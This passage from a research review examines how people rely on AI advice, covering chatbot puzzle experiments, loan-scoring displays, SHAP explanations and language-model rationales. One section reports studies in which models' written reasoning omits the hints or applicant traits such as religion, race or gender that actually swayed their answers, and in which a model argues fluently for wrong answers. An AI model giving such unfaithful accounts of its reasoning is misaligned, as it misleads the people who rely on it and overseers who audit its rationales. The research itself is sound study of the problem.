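| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, right answers from the AI raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 14. If people behave the same way whatever the AI's overall accuracy, access to it would raise average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 36% of the time. A chatbot that is right half the time would raise it from 46% to 51%. Because people can benefit on average while still following many wrong answers, a firm that looks only at the average would miss the cases in which its staff would have done better alone.

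The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On one randomly placed puzzle without the chatbot, they were 32.6% accurate, compared with 46.9% for participants with unlimited time. Time pressure hardly changed how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers once they had consulted it (72.3%, against 74.6% without a limit). But in an analysis that pooled all the experiments, about 20% of encounters with a wrong answer ended in a productive override, and only 6% did under time pressure.

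### Pay and feedback

In the third experiment, with 450 online participants, Shaw and Nave gave one group 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were not simply relying on it less.

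The admissions forecasters, by contrast, avoided a model after seeing its errors. One probable reason for the difference is that participants who learn that the chatbot makes mistakes can check its next answer to a puzzle, as they can with a maze, but forecasters cannot tell which of a model's predictions will fail. Managers who hire or forecast demand may therefore learn from feedback to distrust a system, but not when to override it.

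Wrong answers from the AI also hurt the accuracy of people who received pay and feedback. They solved 64.2% of puzzles without the AI and 45.5% when the AI had the wrong answer, a loss of about 19 points, compared with about 12 in the other group. Pay and feedback did make people more accurate in every condition. The size of these losses is uncertain because the figures without AI come from a single puzzle per person. The experiment also cannot show whether the money or the feedback mattered more, because the same people received both.

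Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents this research as important for anyone managing people, but the participants were laboratory volunteers and online workers solving short puzzles. They had no colleagues to consult and no responsibility for the consequences.

### Giving up "I don't know"

A manager who is unsure about a candidate or a forecast can postpone the decision or ask for more information. Unlike the puzzle experiments, the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured whether people used such an option. The 3,132 participants, recruited online, were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

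The researchers chose these questions because the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI access declined 36% of the questions and people with access declined 6%. In a replication that used stored wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. Across the groups with no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of all questions correctly and people with access 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake reported an average of 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

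The people with access to the AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones. The AI must therefore have replaced some correct answers they would have given without it, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

The choice of questions makes the harm look larger than it would be in ordinary use. Participants did not know that the questions had been chosen to make the AI fail, so anyone who had found chatbots usually right about such facts could reasonably expect the same here. This weakens Marcoccia and colleagues' argument that following the advice cannot count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the advice was nearly always wrong. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly. Nobody has yet tested whether AI advice reduces "I don't know" answers as much when the AI is usually right. In that case, answering more often could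 be an improvement.

In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. The researchers expected the penalty to make people decline more often, but to have a smaller effect when AI was available. The second part of this prediction failed in all three experiments. In the experiment with 843 participants, which repeated the payment rule before every question, the penalty raised the share of questions that participants declined from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. The two increases did not differ significantly.

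The penalty also made participants more careful with the AI. They requested its advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got 16% of the questions right instead of 11%. Even so, at these rates, people with AI access lost about 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for people without it. Anyone could have avoided the loss by declining every question.

### Procedures that reduce following of wrong advice

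In both sets of experiments, participants followed wrong advice less often when they were paid for accuracy, and in the puzzles they also received immediate feedback. Many firms could not offer managers either one, because a firm may learn the result of a decision years later or never. Changing when the recommendation appears is easier, since it does not require knowing the right answer.

Hiding the recommendation until a person asks for it does little if nearly everyone asks. Marcoccia and colleagues offer an indirect comparison between their last experiment, which displayed the AI's answer automatically, and the one before it, which made people ask for it. With no money at stake, people got 7% of questions right when the answer was automatic and 11% when they had to ask. They declined almost nothing in either case (1% and 2%).

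Another option is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with online participants who replaced ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide first and could then revise, some had to wait for the recommendation, and some had to request it. Taken together, these procedures made participants follow wrong recommendations less often than when the recommendation and its explanation appeared immediately. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this most, so such designs may be hard to keep in use.

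People who answer first can compare their answer with the AI's and notice a disagreement. In Logg and colleagues' main experiments, participants first made their own estimate, then moved on average between a third and a half of the way towards the algorithm's advice. Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chat before thinking about the puzzle, and they adopted about four in five of the AI's wrong answers. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to whether people answered first, especially since a person can compromise on a numerical estimate but not on the answer to a puzzle.

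Committing first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. If most of the extra rejections are of correct recommendations, committing first lowers accuracy even though people follow wrong advice less often.

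## Laboratory experiments that disclose a model's inputs, accuracy or reasons

Besides asking people to answer before they see a recommendation, researchers have tested telling them more about the system. They gave different groups the same outputs from a predictive model, such as prices, quantities or risk scores, but varied the information that came with them. In these experiments, listing the model's inputs clearly improved forecasts. Showing people how the whole model works did not, and it sometimes made them worse at catching errors or less willing to follow good advice.

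### Inputs

Someone who knows a fact that an algorithm lacks should adjust the algorithm's forecast for that fact and otherwise leave the forecast alone. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) suspected that people instead take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and give the algorithm the same weight in every case, whether or not they have private information about it. They call this naïve advice-weighting.

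Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products. The manager predicts 150 for the first, knowing that a promotion will add 40 units, and 120 for the second, with no special knowledge about it. Weighting the manager's and algorithm's forecasts equally gives final forecasts of 125 and 110. If actual sales are 140 and 100, the manager followed the algorithm too closely on the first product and not closely enough on the second. Adding 40 to the algorithm's first forecast and leaving its second unchanged would have given the correct figures.

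In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by between 20% and 61%.

In a second experiment, the researchers told people which inputs the algorithm used but not how it combined them, and prediction error fell by 25%. The manager in the example is right to add 40 units for the promotion only if the algorithm has not already allowed for it, and otherwise counts the promotion twice. The manager could check this from a list of inputs, but not from a figure for the algorithm's overall accuracy.

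A third experiment steered people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and error fell by 34%. Aloysius similarly advises demand planners to step in only if they know about a special event.

These figures all measure prediction quality, and they may not carry over to every managerial decision. A planner can estimate how many units a sales promotion will add and include them in the forecast. A manager who thinks a candidate interviewed badly has no such number, and may be wrong about how much the interview reveals.

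### Less precise scores

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, found that people made better decisions when told only that a risk score was above 50% than when told the exact score, such as 55%. The participants were 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors, who read simplified versions of real applications and approved those whose borrowers they expected to repay on time. They earned 10 cents for each correct decision.

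One group saw only the application, and another also saw the AI's exact score. Three more groups learned only whether the score was above their group's threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. The 50% group did best. Its decisions were 4 percentage points more accurate than those of the group with exact scores and 6 points more accurate than those of the group without AI, so showing the exact score added only about 2 points. The 50% group also decided about 7% faster than the group with exact scores.

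Withholding information can help when people give the AI too little weight. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying on time. A loan officer who dislikes the application and only partly trusts the model will probably refuse. If the officer learns only that the chance is above 50%, this applicant looks the same as one with a 90% chance, and the officer may approve. Applicants with a 90% chance lose little, because the officer would approve them either way.

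The threshold has to be at the point where someone relying on the model alone would switch from refusing to approving. That was 50% in the experiment because correct approvals and correct refusals earned the same bonus. It would be 90% for a bank that loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan. Dreyfuss and Hoong included the 30% and 70% thresholds to check whether any simplification would work as well, and both led to less accurate decisions than the 50% threshold.

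In this experiment, the specialists' own reading of an application did not help to predict repayment once the AI's score was taken into account. They therefore had no basis for choosing good overrides, so their accuracy must have risen because they followed the model more often. Coarse scores could do harm where people have useful information that the score doesn't reflect. An officer who knows that an applicant spent an employment gap earning a certificate might reasonably override a score of 45% but not one of 5%, and couldn't tell which it was from "below 50%".

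When their choice had financial consequences, over half of the specialists preferred a yes/no signal or no AI at all to the full score, and those who chose the yes/no signal gave up more than a third of their bonus per case to get it. Showing people less information therefore has an advantage over procedures that force them to think first, which participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment rated poorly.

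AI assistance helped some specialists much more than others. Men gained almost four times as much as women, although the two groups were about equally accurate without it. Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute this to a difference in willingness to rely on the AI. Specialists with less industry experience were less accurate on their own and gained more. These comparisons involve few people, because the 150 specialists were split into five groups of about 30. The researchers also estimate that choosing a threshold for each person from their past decisions would add another 2.5 points, but this is a prediction from a statistical model of the first experiment's data.

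### Interpretable models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; conference publication 2021) describes an early test of whether interpretable models help people make decisions. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

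The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. In each group, half could see the model's weights. A fifth group had no model. The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, so only the models' presentation differed.

Participants practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two were unusual in having more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

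People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so seeing the weights helped them understand it. But they did not follow it more closely on the ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped because the model was more accurate than they were. On the two odd apartments, people who could see a model's weights corrected its errors less than people who could not. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

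Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartments themselves. In their fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual apartments. Without the message, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less than people who didn't, but the message practically eliminated this difference.

The third experiment supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who could see its weights corrected its large errors better than in the first two experiments. They may have noticed the strange layout while they had only the apartment to look at. The evidence is weaker because it comes from comparing separate experiments, whereas the researchers assigned the warning message at random.

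Knowing the model's weights also does little to help people find this kind of error. The model's arithmetic was correct for the odd apartments, so checking it would have revealed nothing wrong. Participants needed to notice that the apartment was unlike those for which the model usually works. A firm could have its software flag unusual cases, whether or not it also displays the model.

### Repeated decisions with uncertain results

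Unlike estimating the price of one apartment, much of management involves making the same decision every day, with luck affecting each result. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) studied such decisions in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*. Their 609 online participants, all college graduates, played the manager of a bread shop and ordered loaves each day before knowing how many customers would come. Daily demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves for half of the participants and between 50 and 950 for the other half.

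For 30 of the rounds, most participants entered an order, saw the AI's recommendation and chose between the two. A control group had no AI. The other groups differed in what they learned about it:

| What participants learned | Share of recommendations followed | Trust in AI at the end (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| General information only (black box) | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Why the AI recommends what it does | 46.5% | 4.19 |
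| How it calculates an order, step by step | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Both why and how | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Its total profit so far, beside their own | 48.2% | 4.84 |

Participants who saw the full account of why and how followed the AI significantly less often than those with the black box. The evidence of a drop was weaker for those who saw only the calculation (p = 0.074). Following the AI less was a mistake for nearly everyone, because only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than it did. Participants could have earned about 3% more when demand was steady and 27% more when it was volatile by always accepting the AI's recommendations.

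Altintas and colleagues think that people who saw the calculation believed they could do it better themselves. They call this computational overconfidence and infer it from participants' written comments. It fits the theory that explanations create an illusion of understanding, which predicts that people will override more correct recommendations. But the researchers did not measure how well people thought they understood the AI, so the cause of the drop is less certain than the drop itself.

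Participants with volatile demand followed more of the AI's recommendations than those with steady demand (48.3% against 37.5%), but rated their trust in it one point lower (3.82 against 4.82). They probably doubted their own orders even more than the AI's. Their reliance declined over the rounds. Demand could be anywhere between 50 and 950, so even the best possible order would often look wrong at the end of the day. Participants may have judged the AI by these daily misses, although its purpose was to maximise profit over many days.

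The running total of profit could have corrected this misjudgment, because it showed the AI ahead in the long run despite its bad days. The group that saw it reported the most trust and followed the AI about as often as the black-box group. In the admissions experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, people lost confidence in a good model after seeing its errors one by one. A cumulative record may be a better way to disclose accuracy than a list of hits and misses. But the researchers recruited the profit group in September 2022, four months after the others, so differences between the recruits could explain some of the higher trust.

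### Explanations of single outputs

Managers usually need to decide about one applicant or one order rather than understand a whole model, and most commercial explanation tools try to show what drove that one output. SHAP, a widely used method, divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model starts from a 50% chance that a used car is worth more than $15,000. Knowing only the mileage raises this to 70%, knowing only the age raises it to 60%, and knowing both raises it to 90%. Mileage adds 20 points if it is considered first and 30 if it is considered after age, so SHAP credits it with the average, 25 points. Age gets 15 points by the same method, and the two credits add up to the full rise of 40 points.

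*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested SHAP explanations with 200 online participants. Participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw a SHAP explanation of each AI answer. The model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that half the answers participants saw were wrong. Participants received no feedback.

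A switch was helpful if a person moved from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and harmful if they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The average participant made 0.6 helpful switches and 1.0 harmful ones, and so ended up with slightly fewer right answers than before seeing the AI's answers.

After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers then estimated the links between these ratings and the harmful switches. Perceived transparency had one beneficial link and two harmful ones:

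- Directly, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches: −0.255.
- They also thought the AI more competent, and people who thought so made more harmful switches: 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211.
- They held the AI more responsible for the outcome, and people who did so made more harmful switches: 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217.

The sum is 0.173, so overall, people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches. This would explain how an explanation can help people scrutinise an AI and still leave them more exposed to its errors. It is also some of the little direct evidence for the theory that transparency makes people feel less responsible.

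However, the evidence that explanations set off this chain is weak. The experiment randomised only whether people saw explanations, and seeing them raised perceived transparency by a modest 0.192. Multiplying this by the total of 0.173 gives a near-zero effect on harmful switches, about 0.03. Seeing explanations also had small correlations with harmful switches (0.105), trust (0.097) and responsibility (0.100). None of these is statistically significant, since with 200 people a correlation has to reach about 0.14.

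The stronger links are between ratings and behaviour, but either could have influenced the other, because participants gave their ratings after judging all 12 cars. Someone who had often adopted the AI's answers might afterwards describe it as competent and responsible to make sense of having done so. Matschak and colleagues show that trust, felt responsibility and harmful switching are associated, but not that adding SHAP explanations to a tool increases any of them.

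### When explanations make checking cheaper

A SHAP chart shows what influenced a model's valuation of a car, but a person still cannot tell from it what the car is worth. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people could check the explanations against the maze itself, and the explanations made them less likely to follow wrong answers. The AI named one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a coloured line from the start to that exit, and the line went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

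The benefit of explanations depended on how hard the maze was. In the first experiment (340 participants), explanations made no reliable difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. On 50 by 50 mazes, participants given explanations accepted fewer wrong answers, and in an exploratory analysis they were also more accurate overall.

The format of the explanation also mattered. Some participants got the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"), which they had to trace on the maze themselves. The words contained the same information as the line, but these participants accepted about as many wrong answers as those who got no explanation. Another group saw the line coloured blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong answer, although it had only 15 people.

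Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for a correct answer instead of one cent. These results suggest that explanations don't always lead people to agree uncritically.

Explanations therefore help only if using them to check an answer takes much less effort than working it out alone. A second condition, which the mazes also met, is that every wrong answer comes with an explanation containing a visible mistake. Explanations in business sometimes meet both conditions. If a tool rejects an applicant because a required licence is missing and links to the relevant page, a manager can open the page and see whether the licence is there. But an explanation such as "The experience score counted most against this applicant" might accurately account for a bad recommendation without revealing the error, even to a manager who reads it closely.

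SHAP charts and visible regression weights did little to help people catch errors in the car and apartment experiments, perhaps because both displays accurately describe how the model works even when its prediction is wrong.

### Loan officers who avoid explanations

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided who would see an explanation. In a workplace, managers often have to click a button to see one, and they can choose not to. Chan studied which people choose to look and how they use the explanation.

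The participants, recruited online to act as loan officers for a private American lender, considered two real borrowers, one of whom the AI rated as a low risk and the other as a high risk. Following the AI meant favouring the low-risk borrower, and overriding it meant treating both equally. The money was real, but a participant's choice took effect only if Chan drew it at random. Chan (2025), in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, registered the design in advance, with a planned sample of 2,500 and these main variations:

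| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| The participant's bonus | A fixed $0.50, or $1.00 that depended on repayment |
| Access to the explanation | Always shown, never shown, or optional |
| Hint before an optional explanation | None, that the AI might use financial factors, or that it might use demographics |
| Content of the explanation | A general description of the AI; the same plus SHAP results for financial factors; or the same plus SHAP results for financial factors, race and gender |
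| Known difference between the borrowers | Race and gender, or whether their phone number was odd or even |

The phone numbers are a good control because participants still read about a difference between the borrowers, but one that nobody could feel guilty about using.

Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were 8.8 percentage points (19.5%) more likely than the others to avoid the explanation, according to a summary of Chan's results. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that the gap was about 10 points when the wording drew attention to fairness. It faded when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics. Participants who only wanted to save time or avoid technical detail would have avoided those explanations just as much.

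The information participants were avoiding could change their decisions. When the explanation revealed that race and gender had contributed to the higher risk rating, participants were 7.4 percentage points (40.6%) more likely to move to an equal allocation. This implies an increase from about 18% to about 26%, so most participants still did not treat the borrowers equally after learning how the AI had reached its rating. The result was the same after Chan controlled for participants' own estimates of how the loans would perform, which they were paid to make accurately. Participants therefore seem to have made the extra overrides because they objected to the AI's reasons, not because they thought its prediction was wrong.

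Avoiding the explanation did not protect people from blame when others knew they had avoided it. Chan let participants pay a small amount to reduce someone else's bonus. Participants imposed penalties worth 13.3% of earnings on people who had a repayment bonus and accepted a biased recommendation. Penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had affected the recommendation.

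At a lender, then, the staff whose pay gives them the most reason to accept the AI's answer may not read optional explanations. The size of the effect in a real bank is hard to predict from online participants with a dollar at stake. Professional loan officers have more money to lose, but they also answer to supervisors and must comply with anti-discrimination law, so some might open the explanation to protect themselves.

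### What people will pay for an explanation

People might also leave explanations unopened because they misjudge how useful they are. Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between fairness and profit. Participants earned money for correctly predicting whether a past borrower had repaid, and they could buy an explanation of the AI's rating. The registered plan was for 1,000 to 1,600 participants and two versions of the AI, one with two inputs and one with four.

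To measure how much participants valued the explanation, Chan asked each of them to name the highest price they would pay for it. A random draw then set the actual price, and participants bought the explanation at that price if it was no higher than the one they had named. They could not gain by misstating their highest price, because naming too little risked missing an explanation they wanted, and naming too much risked having to buy it for more than they wanted to pay.

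The case was a borrower rated "high risk" who had spent a two-year employment gap earning a professional certificate. Until participants learn about the certificate, they have reason to think the gap followed a dismissal. They would then predict default whether or not the gap caused the rating, so the explanation cannot change their answer and has little value.

Once they know about the certificate, the explanation can change their answer, because they should switch to predicting repayment if it shows that the gap caused the rating. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the gap caused the rating, a correct prediction pays $1, and switching when the gap is the cause raises the chance of being right from 35% to 65%. The explanation is then worth 0.5 × 0.3 × $1, or 15 cents.

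Participants' offers nevertheless fell after they heard about the certificate. Chan concludes that people did not think through what they would do under each possible explanation. They may have felt that the certificate had already settled the question, although it only gave them a reason to ask it. Explanations improved accuracy in this experiment, so people were undervaluing them.

Participants in the maze experiments, by contrast, valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow. People can notice that an explanation saves them effort while they do the task, but they have to reason to see the value of one that must be combined with private information. A brief tutorial on that reasoning raised offers in Chan's experiment. A firm could avoid the problem by displaying the information without waiting for a request, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did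 with their algorithm's inputs.

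## Laboratory experiments in which a language model shows its reasoning

The reasons a language model writes have no fixed link to its answer. The model generates them word by word, like any other text, and can generate a fluent argument for an answer it reached on different grounds or for one that a user picked. A SHAP chart, by contrast, is calculated from the model, so an input that changes the prediction a lot is shown as a large contribution.

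To prepare the experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each of 12 factual questions was right and, separately, why the wrong answer was right. It wrote a paragraph of argument every time, and only three of the 12 paragraphs for wrong answers contradicted themselves.

Readers often assume that such text describes how the system works. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, nine treated its responses as a more or less faithful description of how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

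### Whether the reasons match the decision

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it accurately reflects what drove the answer. One way to test this is to add a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model then answers B, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 this way. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that the models often left out what had influenced them, and that for some kinds of hint they disclosed it only 25% of the time.

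Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, and compared each model's trace with the answer it gave the user. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Words related to the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer in 55.4% of these cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The share with hint words only in the trace ranged from 20% to 95% across models. Keyword searches are crude, since words like "source" and "pattern" can turn up for other reasons. Still, a manager who sees only the answer and a short rationale could easily miss an influence that the trace would have revealed.

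Similar omissions occur in ordinary decisions, without artificially planted hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models screen job, loan and university applications, and changed one detail at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases in which the decision changed. For one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

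In the hiring task, several models favoured women, or candidates with names associated with Black Americans, by about 3 to 5 points, but gender and race seldom appeared among the stated reasons. *Thought Branches* (2025) likewise describes the effects of ethnicity and gender on résumé screening as "virtually never mentioned" in models' reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues' method can't establish how common such omissions are, because it discards any influence cited in more than 30% of the changed decisions. The effects are also small, so most candidates would get the same decision whatever their gender or race. But an employer who checked the rationales for discrimination would probably not find it.

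### A hiring manager who knows something the AI lacks

Even a faithful rationale can cover only the information the model had. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, 752 participants saw no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. They first judged 20 candidates without a personality score, and then 20 with the score, which the AI did not have. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, whether they made it before or after seeing the recommendation, and got no feedback between rounds.

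The reasoning appeared on the screen word by word, as it does in commercial chatbots. Participants in the group without reasoning watched a spinner labelled "AI is thinking" for as long as the brief reasoning would have taken to appear. They therefore also had the impression that the AI was reasoning, but could not read the reasoning.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
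| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, without the personality score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, with the personality score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy once participants had the score (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Participants in every group used the personality score well and followed the AI less once they had it, but those who read the AI's reasoning moved away from it less. They agreed with the AI about 4 percentage points more often than the others, a difference of slightly less than one decision in 20. This extra agreement probably made their decisions less accurate, because the researchers had designed the task so that people with the personality score would be more accurate than the AI.

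The smaller gains in accuracy are harder to interpret, because each gain is accuracy in the second half of the experiment minus accuracy in the first. Seeing the reasoning appears to have helped participants a little in the first half, when the AI was more accurate than they were. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 78% in a group that sees no reasoning, and from 61% to 77% in a group that does. The second group's gain is two points smaller, but one of those points comes from its higher accuracy in the first half. Showing the reasoning therefore probably lowered accuracy on decisions made with private information by less than the 2 to 3 points by which the gains differ.

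### What deciding first rules out

The AI's argument most likely persuaded some participants in this experiment to abandon, or not to reconsider, a view they had already formed. They had entered their own answer before the recommendation appeared, so the result could not be due to anchoring, in which people start from a number or verdict they have been shown and adjust too little. They also could not have used the argument as a substitute for looking at the candidate.

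Participants decided first in each round, but the many arguments they read about education and experience over 20 rounds may have led them to start weighing those two scores as the AI did. Their first answers would then have moved towards the AI's, and the agreement figures would include this shift because they count final decisions.

Giving three paragraphs of reasons instead of one had no measurable effect on persuasion, although earlier research had generally found longer arguments more convincing. This fits the theory that the mere presence of reasons persuades people, but the experiment did not properly test that theory because no group read an empty rationale.

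### What the artificial task leaves open

The personality score was an exact number that predicted the outcome. The researchers told participants that the AI lacked it, and retrained them on the ten past decisions with the score included. An actual manager instead has an impression from an interview, seldom knows how reliable it is, and may not know whether the AI had similar information. If the impression is misleading, rationales that lead the manager to follow the AI more closely would improve decisions. If it is sound but the manager doesn't realise that the AI lacks it, the loss could be larger than in the experiment.

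Participants also could not reply to the AI. Managers using a chatbot, however, can ask whether it considered a particular fact, or dispute its answer, as consultants did in one study of a language model at work. Chen and colleagues note that experts might resist the reasoning because they are confident in their own knowledge, or accept it more readily because it uses their professional jargon. Testing this requires people who evaluate real applications, such as the screeners in a field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures.

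### Rationales written to persuade

If reasons increase reliance by persuading people, more persuasive reasons should increase it further. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 online participants in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Each participant made 20 predictions about either whether a secondary-school student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. They saw the same facts as the AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Unlike Chen and colleagues' participants, they learned after each prediction whether they had been right.

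One group saw only the AI's prediction. The other groups also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o was prompted to give its prediction before explaining it, so the explanation could not have influenced the prediction.

The researchers had expected reliance to rise with persuasiveness and accuracy to fall, but neither happened:

- **Accuracy** did not differ significantly between the four groups.
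- **Reliance** was significantly higher with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The increase was weaker with persuasive explanations (p < 0.09), and it tapered off with extremely persuasive ones.
- **Response time** was much longer and more variable with extremely persuasive explanations. The clock started only once the whole text had appeared, so the delay was not just time spent waiting for it.

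The extreme versions contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off. Some participants may have spent the extra time deciding whether to believe what they read, but the experiment did not record how they used it.

Because the AI was right more often than wrong, following it more should have raised accuracy slightly, unless the additional predictions people followed were mostly wrong. An exploratory analysis suggests this happened, since reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Marusich and colleagues also found that about 31% of participants who saw neutral explanations or none were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% of those who saw explanations in either persuasive style, but this difference could be due to chance.

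### Unedited traces and arguments on both sides

Chen and colleagues rewrote the AI's trace before showing it, and Marusich and colleagues used explanations written after the fact, so neither experiment could test whether the hesitations in an original trace help readers notice errors. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people the original trace in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Their online participants, all high-school graduates, judged whether an AI, DeepSeek R1, had correctly solved eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve alone, and the researchers chose problems so that the AI was wrong on half. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

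| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, showing the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This doesn't support their conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. That conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, because it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. However, each group had only 25 people, so every percentage comes from about 100 judgments, and a difference of 7 points is about seven judgments. The apparent harmlessness of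 traces and the benefit of two-sided arguments are therefore both uncertain.

Participants also rated whether each text had helped them understand how the AI got its answer. They called the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the trace 56.5%, although a different model had written the argument afterwards. Participants accepted the AI's answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not, but they judged the answer correctly less often when they found the trace helpful (56% versus 67%). A confusing trace may therefore be a useful warning. But participants gave these ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer it led to.

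### Sources to check

People who cannot judge an AI's reasoning may still be able to check its facts. Kim and colleagues asked 308 American adults, recruited online, eight yes/no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question, and half its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, with links to three sources, with both or with neither. The sources were real and mostly accurate.

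| What came with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Participants' accuracy over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources alone made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones, but adding an explanation reversed most of that reduction. People often followed wrong answers overall because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

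A firm might still do better to keep the explanations. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, they would make more correct decisions with sources and an explanation than with sources alone once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Current models probably exceed that on simple factual questions. The firm's staff would then make more correct decisions overall with explanations, but would catch fewer of the AI's errors.

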